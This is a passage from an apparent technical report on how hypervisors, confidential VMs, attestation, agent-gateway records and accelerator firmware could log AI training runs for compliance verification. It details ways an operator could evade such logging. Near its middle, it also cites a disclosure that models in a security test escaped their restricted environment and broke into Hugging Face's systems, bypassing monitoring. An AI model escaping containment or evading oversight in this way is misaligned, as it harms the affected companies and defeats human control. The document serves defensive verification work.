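The hypervisor controls which parts of the server's memory each guest can use. The guest's kernel keeps tables that translate its programs' addresses into guest addresses, and the hypervisor keeps a second set that translates guest addresses into physical addresses. The processor applies both sets on every access. If the second set has no entry for an address, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, a switch called a trap.

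Hypervisors also use traps to imitate devices. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, describe how this works in Linux's KVM hypervisor:

1. The hypervisor leaves the addresses of the device's registers out of the guest's second set of tables.
2. The guest tries to write to one of those registers, and the missing entry causes a trap.
3. The hypervisor reads the value and does what the device would have done, such as sending a packet.
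4. The guest carries on.

The hypervisor can record each of these accesses, whether or not the guest has a logger of its own. If the guest encrypts its disk or network traffic, the record still includes when data was transferred and how much, but not its contents.

Finally, the hypervisor creates virtual machines, loads their first software, gives them processor time and stops them. For the hidden run, its log on one of the 64 servers might look like this, with invented values:

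| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Day 1, 09:05:10 | Creation of virtual machine 17, with the hash of its disk image |
| Day 1, 09:05:12 | Assignment of accelerators 0 to 7 to virtual machine 17 |
| Day 1, 09:05:15 | Start |
| Day 3, 09:06:02 | Stop, and release of the accelerators |

These entries are useful only if the operator creates a new virtual machine for each job. An operator could instead start one large virtual machine per server in January and run every job inside it until December. The log would then show that each virtual machine held eight accelerators all year, and the hidden run would leave no entry. An agreement that relied on this layer would have to require a separate virtual machine for each run, and the verifier would need a way to check that no virtual machine had run two jobs.

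A hypervisor can also read a guest's memory and try to work out which programs are running. It has to know how the guest's kernel arranges its data, and a tenant with root can change that arrangement. Confidential virtual machines exist partly to stop the hypervisor from reading guest memory.

### Passthrough of accelerators

Emulating an accelerator would be very slow, so hypervisors usually give a guest direct access to the real one, which is called device passthrough. The hypervisor maps the accelerator's registers into the guest's tables, and the guest's writes then go straight to the hardware without a trap. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* notes that virtual machines often use direct device access when they need the highest performance, and that from the host's side this makes the virtual machine a userspace driver. The hypervisor therefore misses what the kernel misses when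 a program writes directly to an accelerator's doorbell.

The accelerator also reads and writes main memory by itself, so the hypervisor has to keep it out of other guests' memory. It does this with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that translates the addresses a device uses, much as page tables do for programs. The IOMMU limits every access but gives the hypervisor no record of the ones it permits.

The hypervisor can still keep a good record of which guest holds each accelerator and for how long, because it must set up the IOMMU before a guest can use one. In SeKVM, the version of KVM that Li and colleagues built, the IOMMU's tables cannot change once the guest has started, so one log entry at startup stays accurate for as long as the guest runs. For the hidden run, the hypervisors would together record 512 accelerators held for 48 hours. A system-call log supports the same figure, but a tenant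 with root can alter it, unlike the hypervisor's log.

### Mediation and its cost in speed

The hypervisor could put itself back in the path by leaving the doorbell out of the guest's tables, so that every ring caused a trap. Li and colleagues measured the cost of a trap in processor cycles on an Arm server with eight cores:

| Operation | Ordinary KVM | SeKVM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call to the hypervisor that does no work | 2,896 | 3,720 |
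| Access to a device imitated in the host's kernel | 3,831 | 4,864 |
| Access to a device imitated by a separate program | 9,288 | 10,903 |

At two billion cycles per second, 3,831 cycles take 1.9 microseconds. If each 10-second training step needed 1,000 rings, the traps would add about 2 milliseconds, or 0.02%. This rough estimate uses a figure from an old processor and leaves out the time needed to find and copy the commands behind each ring. Still, it suggests that the overhead of trapping doorbells might be acceptable for training that submits its work in large pieces.

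The network card is harder to monitor from the hypervisor. If the GPU rings the card's doorbell itself, the main processor isn't involved, so the hypervisor has nothing to trap. If a thread on the main processor forwards the signal, the hypervisor can trap it, but Baydamirli and colleagues reached about 257 million messages per second this way. If each message rang the doorbell separately, the traps alone would occupy nearly 500 processor cores.

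Mediated sharing is the more common way to keep the hypervisor involved. Several guests share one accelerator, and each gets a virtual accelerator that depends on software in the host. In the most thorough version, the guest sends all its commands to the host, which checks each one and passes it on, so a logger in the host could record every command. In lighter versions, only the set-up goes through the host and commands go straight to the accelerator, so the log is little better than under passthrough.

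Li and colleagues' tests of virtual network cards give some idea of the trade-off. With ordinary KVM, a guest could send data in bulk at nearly the speed of a machine without a hypervisor, because its driver batched packets and sent them without a trap. SeKVM was slower at this because the driver needed permission for each packet. When Li and colleagues also moved packet handling out of the host's kernel, some network tests ran at less than half the speed. An accelerator might do better or worse than a network card, depending on how much work each command starts.

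Large training runs use whole accelerators, so their operators have no reason of their own to choose mediated sharing. The verifier would be asking them to give up speed just for the log. The verifier would also have to trust the host's accelerator driver, which is large and often partly closed source.

### Proofs about small kernels

A hypervisor can be much smaller than a general-purpose operating system, so it is more likely to meet Anderson's third condition. Engineers have gone beyond reading and testing the code of a few systems by using formal verification. In this method, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code behaves as specified in every case the model covers.

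The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel that can also work as a hypervisor. A microkernel leaves drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs. When seL4's developers finished the first proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and took ten person-years. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each line of code it covered.

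The central result is functional correctness, which means the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. On some processors, further proofs cover the compiled code and show that programs cannot read or change each other's data without permission. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. People have found errors in the parts outside the proof, including the support for multiple processor cores and Intel's virtualisation features.

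seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those parts. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of assembly code, the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and hardware that works correctly and that nobody has tampered with. It assumes that devices which access memory by themselves are either absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long something takes.

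This assumption excludes devices such as an accelerator under passthrough. An IOMMU would normally contain the accelerator, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified version takes the IOMMU into account. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors are still in progress. According to an older list of caveats from seL4, the proof for Intel-type processors leaves out the virtualisation features and has no security theorems. A verifier could run seL4 as a hypervisor on an AI server, but the configuration would largely lack a proof of correctness.

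Li and colleagues started from KVM, a hypervisor already in use. KVM and Linux together have more than two million lines of code, far too many to verify, so they split the system in two. A small core, KCore, runs with the highest privilege and controls all access to guests' memory and processor registers. Everything else, including the host's Linux kernel, runs with less privilege in a part called KServ. KServ still schedules guests and emulates devices, but it must go through KCore for anything that touches a guest's data. KCore has 3,800 lines, plus a cryptographic library of 10,100 lines that others had verified.

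The proof shows that KServ and other guests can neither read nor change a guest's private data, even if an attacker controls all of KServ. It covers several processor cores, shared memory tables and passthrough. It assumes that the compiler, the proof software and the hardware model are correct, that the system is sound when it first starts, and that it has safe storage for its keys. It does not cover leaks through timing and similar side channels. Writing the proofs took two person-years and exposed several bugs in earlier versions. One bug would have let KServ change a device's memory tables after the guest had started. A logger that recorded device assignments only at the start would have missed that change.

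### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

The first large commercial use of this approach came in June 2026, when AWS made its Graviton5 servers generally available (InfoQ, 2026). Their hypervisor includes the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component written in Rust. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine mediates all access to guests' memory, processor registers and devices. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes a division of labour like SeKVM's, in which the older and larger Nitro Hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources and schedules guests, but the engine checks every request that would affect a guest's state.

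AWS has proved that the verified operations behave as specified, cause no run-time or memory errors, and preserve the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a proof of correctness for all operations, which then had about 260,000 lines. By the summer of 2026 the proof had about 330,000 lines, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues described its coverage more narrowly: the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management for guests, various utility calls, and part of the handling of failed memory accesses. The proof did not yet cover how PCI devices or virtual interrupts are managed.

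Accelerators normally connect to a server as PCI devices, so this gap affects the events that matter most to an AI verifier. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so its use in production doesn't show that the same engine would work on servers full of accelerators. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which a verifier would need to do.

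| Needed on an AI server | seL4 | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof for several processor cores | No | Yes | Locks and similar parts proved separately |
| Proof that guests are isolated | Incomplete for hypervisor use | Yes, on Arm | Yes, for the covered operations |
| Proof that covers device assignment | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Proof that a log is complete | No | No | No |

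### Isolation and complete logs

Isolation proofs usually rest on a property called noninterference. Suppose two copies of a server differ only in guest A's private data. If guest B sees the same things on both copies, whatever anyone does, B cannot learn anything about the difference. Proving that every operation keeps B's view the same on both copies shows that A's data stays private.

A hypervisor that records nothing can satisfy noninterference. Some logs would even violate it, because they reveal what the guest did to somebody outside the guest. SeKVM's proof already has to allow certain deliberate releases of data, such as what a guest sends through a virtual device, and a designer would have to add the log to those exceptions.

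Functional correctness is closer to what a verifier wants. The designer could specify that the hypervisor adds a log entry whenever it assigns a device or starts or stops a guest, then prove that the code meets the specification. SeKVM looks like a good place to try this because KCore's whole interface is 20 calls and five fault handlers, few enough for two parties that distrust each other to go through one by one. KCore would still depend on KServ to store or send the entries, because KServ contains the drivers. If KCore numbered and signed each entry, KServ could withhold entries but could not alter them, and a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing entry as soon as a later one arrived.

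### Tens of thousands of lines, or millions

Baker and colleagues are optimistic about this layer. They write that some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code. A security expert they interviewed was confident that a hypervisor like KVM would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing.

That figure is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' count of more than two million lines, probably because it covers only KVM's own code and leaves out the host's Linux kernel. KVM relies on that kernel to allocate memory, schedule guests and run devices, and in an ordinary installation all of this code has the same privilege. A flaw in a network driver on the host could therefore let an attacker alter the log, so the host's kernel is part of the trusted computing base and should be counted.

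Baker and colleagues were describing the attack surface, the part of a system that an attacker can reach, and the smaller figure is more reasonable for that purpose. A tenant attacks from inside a guest and mostly reaches KVM's own code and the virtual devices, whereas a site operator logs in to the host with root over the whole kernel.

The estimate does fit a hypervisor divided the way SeKVM is. KCore and its cryptographic library have 13,900 lines, less than 1% of the total for KVM with Linux. Baker and colleagues also suggest writing a specialised operating system that omits the many functions AI servers don't need, and formally verifying it. Either route seems better than auditing KVM as it stands, but both require new engineering. For example, SeKVM's published version runs on Arm and derives from Linux 4.18, a kernel from 2018.

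### Tenants and site operators

A tenant can disable every logger inside its guest without changing the hypervisor's log entries. To change those, it has to find a flaw in the hypervisor and break out of the guest. The proofs about SeKVM and the Nitro engine address this attack. If the cloud company is honest, a verifier could ask it for the log.

The site operator installs the hypervisor, so the operator can choose one with no logger, modify an approved one, or run the servers without a hypervisor. A proof about the approved code gives no protection if the server is running something else. The same problem arises when a cloud company is itself bound by the agreement. For example, AWS offers customers attestation that shows any party which software and boot process a virtual machine is using. This evidence is adequate for checking AWS's customers but much less useful for checking AWS, because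 AWS supplies the module that produces it.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

To find out which hypervisor a distant server has loaded, the verifier needs a record that the hypervisor itself cannot rewrite. Measured boot creates one as the server starts. It keeps a hash chain in a register of the server's security chip, the TPM. Suppose the server starts in three stages, firmware, boot loader and hypervisor, whose hashes are m₁, m₂ and m₃:

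1. When the power comes on, the register holds zero. A small piece of code that runs first calculates the hash of the firmware, adds it to the register, and only then starts the firmware. The register now holds R₁ = H(0, m₁).
2. The firmware does the same with the boot loader, so the register holds R₂ = H(R₁, m₂).
3. The boot loader does the same with the hypervisor and its settings, so the register holds R₃ = H(R₂, m₃).
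4. The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
5. The security chip signs R₃ together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate for the key. The random number shows that the answer is new, not a copy of an old one.
7. The verifier calculates R₃ from the hashes of the approved firmware, boot loader and hypervisor, and compares the two values.

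If the operator installs a hypervisor without a logger, m₃ changes and so does R₃. The altered hypervisor cannot hide this, because the boot loader added the hypervisor's hash before starting it. But an altered boot loader could add the approved hypervisor's hash and then start a different hypervisor. The firmware would have recorded the boot loader's alteration in m₂, unless the firmware was altered too. Each stage records the hash of the next, so the reliability of the whole record depends on the code that runs first.

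Baker and colleagues point out that firmware in effect attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. They suggest inspectors may have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that stores the firmware, ideally only the part that runs first.

The verifier also needs reliable approved values. It can calculate the hypervisor's hash by compiling the published source code, if every compiler produces exactly the same result. Firmware hashes usually come from the hardware's maker. For cases where the supplier is helping the operator, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier and operator create the values together by simulating a compliant start-up on equipment that protects the operator's secrets. Such a supplier could also certify keys for false chips, which comparing hashes would not reveal.

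Attestation identifies a hypervisor but doesn't show that a log came from it, so the designer still has to connect the two. The hypervisor can create a signing key when it starts and add the hash of the public key to the register. The verifier then knows that entries signed with that key came from the approved hypervisor, as long as nobody has broken into it since. The verifier also needs a list of which security chip belongs to which server. Otherwise a server running the approved hypervisor could answer on behalf of one that is running something else.

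### Restarts between checks

All of this evidence describes only the most recent start, so a site operator could swap the software on the 64 servers between two checks and every signature would still be genuine.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware has been present continuously, and the same ideas apply to a hypervisor:

- The verifier can send requests at random times and demand a quick answer.
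- A firmware update can remove the option to start the machine without approved software.
- A counter in the hardware can advance whenever the machine runs without approved software.
- Sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters, can show whether the machine was running.

Random requests need the least new hardware. While a server runs the wrong hypervisor, its register holds the wrong value, and restarting the server takes far longer than the time allowed for an answer. If the verifier contacted each server once an hour on average, the 64 servers would miss about 3,072 requests during the run. But the cluster has to accept messages from outside, and Baker and colleagues warn that this may conflict with an air gap, which keeps sensitive machines off external networks.

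The operator can still claim that the 64 servers were switched off for maintenance. The hypervisor's log cannot disprove this, because the hypervisor was not running. A hardware counter could, because it would have advanced by 48 hours' worth of cycles, but someone would first have to build one into the servers' chips.

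## An attested logger in a confidential virtual machine

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the host can alter a logger inside a guest. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the guest's memory, stops the host's software from reading or changing it, and signs a statement about the code the guest started with. Unlike software in an ordinary kernel, a logger in such a guest could hold a signing key that no host administrator can read.

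### How the processor protects a guest

AMD, Intel and Arm each have their own version of the confidential virtual machine. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) explains how AMD's version, SEV-SNP, works. The hypervisor still creates the guest, schedules it and handles its disk and network traffic. But the processor keeps a table of which memory belongs to each guest and checks it during address translation, so the hypervisor's attempts to read or change that memory fail. When the guest pauses, the processor saves the guest's registers in protected memory. To send a packet through the hypervisor, the guest has to copy the request into an area that both can read.

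Attestation works much as it does for a hypervisor, but the statement describes the guest. It contains a hash of the guest's starting software and can include data that lets a remote user set up an encrypted channel to that software. The user can then check the guest without trusting the hypervisor or the host's firmware.

A training run keeps much of its data on accelerators, so they need protection too. NVIDIA pairs a confidential guest with a Hopper or Blackwell GPU that has a confidential mode, and the host passes the whole GPU through to the guest. NVIDIA claims that large language models run on Blackwell at nearly the same speed as without encryption. If this holds for large training runs, a verifier could ask for confidential mode without slowing the operator down much.

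Confidential mode makes a logger in the hypervisor less useful. The hypervisor can still record which guest holds which GPU, but it can no longer read guest memory to find the commands submitted with each doorbell ring.

### A guest whose owner is the suspect

Confidential computing protects the owner of a guest from the host. NVIDIA wrote its deployment guidance for developers who want to run proprietary models on their customers' machines. The developer keeps the keys that decrypt the model and releases them only after successful attestation. NVIDIA says this protects the model from the data's owner and from the platform operator.

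Under an agreement on AI research, the developer may want to hide something. A tenant in a confidential virtual machine still has root and usually chooses the kernel. The encryption also hides the tenant's work from the cloud company, which might otherwise have been a useful witness. A site operator owns both the guest and the host, so protecting one from the other achieves little unless the verifier controls what runs in the guest.

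Attestation also normally serves the guest's owner. In *duet*, Akkus and Rimac (2024) describe it as a way for owners to check that their own applications are intact. They note that an older form of confidential computing, which protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine, lets other users check this too. But the older form requires developers to restructure their programs and doesn't support GPUs.

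The logger needs a compartment inside the guest that the guest's kernel cannot alter, because the guest's owner administers that kernel and could change its behaviour after it has started. The owner could do this even if a verifier required attestation of an approved guest, including its kernel.

### Veil's compartment for logs

Veil builds such a compartment from a feature of SEV-SNP called virtual machine privilege levels. There are four, numbered 0 to 3, and software at a lower number can restrict which memory the higher numbers may read, write or execute. These levels are separate from the usual division between kernel and programs, so a kernel can keep its ordinary privileges and still be unable to touch certain memory. Veil uses the levels as follows:

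| Level | Software |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | A small monitor that controls the other levels |
| 1 | Protected services, including the log store |
| 2 | Programs that need protection from the kernel |
| 3 | The Linux kernel and all ordinary programs |

Normally the hypervisor starts a guest's kernel at level 0. Veil puts its monitor there instead, and the monitor starts the kernel at level 3. The monitor and the services are part of the image that the processor attests, so a remote user can check that they were in place from the beginning.

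The logging service, VeilS-Log, takes its entries from Linux Audit. For an event that the user has marked as critical, such as a program start, it is designed to work like this:

1. The kernel creates the log entry and copies it into memory that the service can read.
2. The kernel asks the hypervisor to switch the processor to level 1.
3. The service adds the entry to a reserved area of memory, which the kernel cannot access.
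4. The processor switches back to level 3, and the kernel carries out the event.

Only the remote user can have log entries deleted, through an authenticated channel. That user is the guest's owner in Veil, but would have to be the verifier in an AI agreement.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the service on a virtual machine with four processors, using five programs that generated between 1,500 and 61,000 log entries per second. The service slowed the programs by 1.4% to 18.7%, compared with 0.3% to 8.7% for Linux Audit alone, which they had modified to keep its log in memory too for a fair comparison. Each log entry needs two switches between levels, and each switch took 7,135 processor cycles, so an entry needs roughly 5 microseconds of switching at three billion cycles per second. A server that recorded 1,000 program starts would spend about 5 milliseconds switching, so the overhead hardly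 matters for a log of large training runs.

Storage is a bigger problem. Ahmad and colleagues suggest reserving 1 GB, which they expect to last about a day, and collecting the log before it fills up. At the highest rate in their tests, 100-byte entries would fill 1 GB in under three minutes. An operator could deliberately produce entries that fast, so the service would have to stop the guest when the store was full. The log is also in memory, and SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability. The host can shut down a guest at any time, and any entries the verifier has not yet collected are lost.

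### The kernel as a source of entries

VeilS-Log protects the entries it receives, but it relies on the kernel to send correct ones. Ahmad and colleagues trust the kernel only until an attacker takes control of it, which they consider enough for finding out how a break-in started. Like HardLog and OmniLog, VeilS-Log is little help if the operator controls the kernel from the start.

Another Veil service could narrow this gap, although the Veil paper presents it separately. It makes the kernel's code read-only and prevents the kernel from executing anything stored as data. When an administrator adds a module, the service checks its signature and loads the module itself, so nobody can alter it between the check and its use. A verifier could approve a kernel with fixed audit rules, use attestation to check that the guest started with it, and rely on this service to keep the code unchanged. The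 verifier would also have to decide who could sign modules.

This combination seems stronger against a tenant than any logger that the guest's kernel can alter. A tenant with root access alone could no longer replace the logger. But the audit rules are data, not code, so a tenant that found a suitable kernel flaw could still change them.

AMD developed a service module for level 0 at about the same time as Veil, but assumed that the guest's operating system was honest. COCONUT-SVSM, a later open-source project, builds on AMD's supporting code. *Trusted in-guest Hypervisor Services with the Secure VM Service Module* (Rödel, 2023) lists the project's uses as a virtual security chip, storage for firmware settings, and moving running guests between hosts. The paper does not list a logger, but the virtual security chip could serve a similar purpose by holding the latest value of a hash chain,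 which the guest's kernel could extend but not reset.

*Erebor*, by Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, starts from an assumption closer to the verifier's. Customers of an online service send private data to a confidential virtual machine, and the software inside, including its operating system, may leak that data intentionally. The design processes the data in restricted containers, which are meant to keep it in rather than to record what happened. But the customer, much like a verifier, is an outsider who has to rely on a guest that somebody else set up.

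### TRACE records

Companies now sell confidential computing as a source of evidence about AI agents. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would govern TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification that combines existing standards into one signed record of the software, rules, data and tools involved in an agent's work. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE contributed the specification, and AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it.

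AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, the developers' own summary of the first draft, includes a sample record. For the agent that launches the hidden run, the main fields would contain something like this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| `subject` | The identity of research-agent-7 |
| `model` | The provider, version and hash of the model that the agent uses |
| `runtime` | `amd-sev-snp`, with a hash of the attested software |
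| `policy` | A hash of the rules in force, and whether they were enforced |
| `data_class` | `confidential` |
| `tool_transcript` | A hash of the list of tool calls, and the number of calls |
| `appraisal` | The result of the attestation check, and who made it |
| `transparency` | A link to an entry in a public, append-only registry |

The model in the record is the one the agent runs on, not the one it trains. The sample has no field for the number of accelerators or the length of a job, which is understandable because the designers had business agents in mind, such as one that processes payments.

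AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes the software that produces these records, a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway runs in protected memory. It checks each tool call the agent sends against written rules, then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain, and at the end of the session it signs a record with a key that never leaves the protected memory. This solves one problem with application logs, because the operator cannot rewrite the chain and sign it again.

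Coverage is still incomplete because the gateway records only the calls that reach it, and the operator has to configure the agent to use it. As with an agent's own log, a job that an employee submits by hand leaves no entry. Even when the agent uses the gateway, the record lists only the tool's name, the class of data and the decision for each call. It would show that the agent called `submit_training_job` and that the rules allowed it, but not that the job needed 512 accelerators. The scheduler is also outside the protected memory, so the gateway cannot verify what the scheduler did with the request.

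The verifier would also have to check the gateway's settings. One mode, called "silent", evaluates the rules but neither blocks nor logs anything. Another setting runs the gateway without special hardware, so the record is signed but not attested. The hardware report covers the configuration, so a verifier that knows the approved values can detect a change.

Siddique (2026), a senior executive at OPAQUE, writes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a record currently covers which tools an agent called, how the rules decided each call, and which rules the gateway had loaded. He leaves extending attestation to the tools themselves and to confidential GPUs for future work. OPAQUE's chief executive makes a broader claim in the company's press release (OPAQUE, 2026), saying that companies can prove what their agents "actually did". The release cites as an example OpenAI's disclosure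 that models in a security test had found an unexpected way out of their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A gateway is weakest in a case like this, because an agent that escapes may never send its calls through the gateway.

### Who decides what to log

When a proprietary model runs on a customer's machines, the model provider decides which events the workload emits and the platform operator decides whether to collect them, according to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*. The guidance recommends that logging of prompts and responses be off by default. NVIDIA wants operators to have enough information to fix faults but not enough to reconstruct confidential data.

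This is a sensible arrangement between two companies that both want the service to work. But either company can keep an event out of the log, and neither represents the verifier. If a developer runs its own model in its own data centre, it makes both decisions.

Some of the information that NVIDIA does want collected would be useful to a verifier. Measurements inside the guest include throughput and how busy the GPUs are, but exclude the data being processed. A security monitoring system receives attestation events, which include the virtual machine's identity, its image version, the time, and the reason for any failure. For the hidden run, the GPU measurements would show 512 busy accelerators, which a system-call log cannot show. But software inside the guest produces these measurements, so their accuracy depends on the guest's owner unless the verifier has approved that software.

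NVIDIA's system for releasing keys is more promising because the workload cannot decrypt the model until the guest passes attestation. If the operator changes an attested component, even to restore service in an emergency, the guest gets no keys until somebody has reviewed and approved the new version. A verifier who takes part in those approvals could require an approved logger in every guest that receives the keys, and a run without the logger would then fail to start.

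That works only if the operator depends on the keys. A company that rents another developer's model depends on them because it has no other copy. But the operator in the example has its own training data and code and can train a new model from scratch, so there may be nothing to withhold from it except the accelerators.

### Machines and events outside the attestation

Even if every server ran an approved confidential guest with Veil or something similar inside, the operator could withdraw 64 servers for the hidden run and start ordinary virtual machines on them, with the GPUs' confidential mode off. The guests on the other 960 servers would continue to produce genuine attestations and accurate logs. An attestation shows that an approved logger started on a particular machine, but provides no evidence about machines that didn't produce one.

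The verifier could demand an answer from every server on a list. But as with a hypervisor, the operator can claim that some of those servers were under repair, or can use servers that are not on the list.

A stronger solution would be an accelerator that works only inside an attested guest. NVIDIA's existing software for confidential GPUs has a "ready" setting that protects a guest's owner from using a GPU that may be unsafe. If the setting is 0 after attestation, the driver does not load, and the only way to recover is to reset the virtual machine. But the setting doesn't stop an operator from using the same GPU in ordinary mode. A restriction on the operator would have to be built into the accelerator or its firmware.

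Work can also go unrecorded inside an attested guest, because programs can still write commands directly to a GPU, bypassing the kernel. Confidential mode protects those commands from the host but doesn't record them.

### The trusted computing base

Confidential computing removes the hypervisor, the host's kernel and the host's administrators from the list of things that could falsify a log, although they can still interrupt it. This is a large reduction compared with a logger in an ordinary virtual machine. The verifier still has to trust the following:

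| Component | Can the verifier examine it? | Possible result of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor and log store | Yes, about 4,100 lines in Veil | Changes to stored entries |
| Guest's kernel | Only in part, because of its size | Missing or false entries |
| Processor's firmware and microcode | Mostly not, because much of it is closed | Access to protected memory |
| Manufacturer's signing keys | No, they have to be secret | False attestations |
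| GPU firmware, if the log covers GPU work | Mostly not, because much of it is closed | False information about the GPU |

The figure in the first row would satisfy Anderson's condition on size, but it somewhat understates how much code must be trusted. Veil's monitor does not yet include the cryptography for attesting its services and communicating with the remote user, and the prototype uses some of the kernel's code while running. Ahmad and colleagues also leave out possible faults in the start-up software that AMD supplies for confidential guests. They believe the monitor is small enough for formal proofs, but they have not produced any.

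The dependencies in the last three rows are hard to reduce, and a supplier that helped the operator could undermine the arrangement. Siddique writes that verifiable evidence "narrows the set of parties you have to trust" but does not eliminate them. Relying on suppliers instead of the operator could still be worthwhile for many agreements, since a chip maker usually has less reason than the operator to hide a particular training run.

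### Physical access

The largest gap is in protection against whoever has physical access to the machine. As Siddique acknowledges, researchers have demonstrated physical attacks that use inexpensive equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel processors. Someone with such a key could sign a statement falsely claiming that an approved logger was running, and the verifier could not distinguish the statement from a real one.

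Siddique says attestation assumes an adversary who works remotely or is a dishonest administrator, not one in physical possession of the machine. Ahmad and colleagues likewise exclude physical attacks from Veil's threat model. The owner of a machine can open its case as well as log in as an administrator, yet NVIDIA describes data in use as inaccessible even to "the owners of the host machines".

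This limit matters little when the tenant of an honest cloud company runs the workload, because the tenant never gets near the hardware. A site operator has the servers in its own building, can work on them for two days or two years, and has far more money than the equipment costs. Attestation against such an operator is only as trustworthy as the verifier's means of keeping people away from the machines, such as seals, cameras and inspections. The Air Force in Anderson's report could take that physical protection for granted.

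## Logging in firmware

Firmware runs beneath the kernel, the hypervisor and any confidential guest, so a logger there could keep working even if the operator replaced all the software above it. Some firmware runs inside the accelerators, whose work the other loggers mostly don't record. But a server contains many pieces of firmware from different suppliers, and most of these pieces have little contact with the workload.

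### Boot, management and accelerator firmware

The server's boot firmware tests the memory, finds a disk and loads the boot loader, which loads the hypervisor or kernel. After that, only a small part of the firmware stays in memory to handle certain hardware faults and requests such as a change to the boot order. The boot firmware could therefore record every start of the server, but not the programs that ran afterwards.

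The management controller is a small computer for managing the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory and network connection, and runs even when the server is off. It can usually read temperatures and power use, but it normally cannot access the programs on the main processors.

Those readings could still help reveal the operator's simplest trick, which is to withdraw 64 servers for maintenance and start them from another disk. A management controller that hasn't been tampered with would record the restarts, and two days of high power use would contradict the claim that the servers were under repair. However, the operator also administers the controllers, so it can usually clear their records, and a site operator may be able to replace their firmware.

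Only the accelerator's firmware is close to the computation. It runs on small processors inside the chip and helps manage queues, memory and power while other parts of the chip do the calculations.

| Firmware | Active during the run? | What it could record about the hidden run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server boot firmware | Hardly | Each start of the 64 servers |
| Management controller | Yes | Restarts, temperatures and power use |
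| Accelerator firmware | Yes | Queues, amounts of work and data, samples of memory |

### Counters and memory inside the accelerator

An accelerator carries out too many operations for its firmware to log each one, so the firmware has to rely on counters or occasional samples of memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and traffic to other GPUs and the rest of the server.

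These counters would fill one of the gaps in a system-call log, which shows that a program held 512 accelerators but not how hard they worked. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100's peak rate for training, the hidden run could have used up to

24,576 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8.8 × 10²² operations.

The counters would give the actual figure, which would be lower because no training run reaches the peak rate all the time.

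Counts can also suggest the type of work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power, network traffic and how busy the accelerators were. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator that disguises its workload. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't help much in this example, because many of the permitted jobs on the other 960 servers are also training runs. The counters don't record the hypothesis or who launched the run.

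The accelerator's memory contains much more information, including the model itself, but the data isn't labeled. A block of numbers might be part of the model, a batch of training data or an intermediate result, depending on how the programmer arranged the memory.

The existing counters are also weak evidence. Ansari considers them the least secure basis for measuring computation on a chip, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of authorised computation. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. But according to estimates Ansari collects, hardware metering has no working prototypes, leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it,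 and another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

The idea of using accelerator firmware to keep records for a verifier goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which is named after a language model. He proposed that the firmware occasionally save a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It would work like this:

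1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the accelerator and briefly freezes it.
2. The firmware copies the weights in the accelerator's memory to the operator's own storage and calculates a hash of them.
3. It stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.
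4. Later, the verifier asks the operator for the weights that match the hash, and for a transcript of the training that produced them, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

The timing has to be random because the operator could otherwise put a different set of weights in memory just before each snapshot.

This proposal handles the lack of labels by requiring the operator to explain the numbers in memory afterwards, so the firmware doesn't have to interpret them. Each accelerator in a large run holds millions or billions of weights, and Shavit thinks an operator plausibly could not find a second, innocent transcript that produces exactly the same weights. The verifier would check the transcript without seeing the operator's secrets or repeating the whole run. Shavit leaves the details of this check as an open problem.

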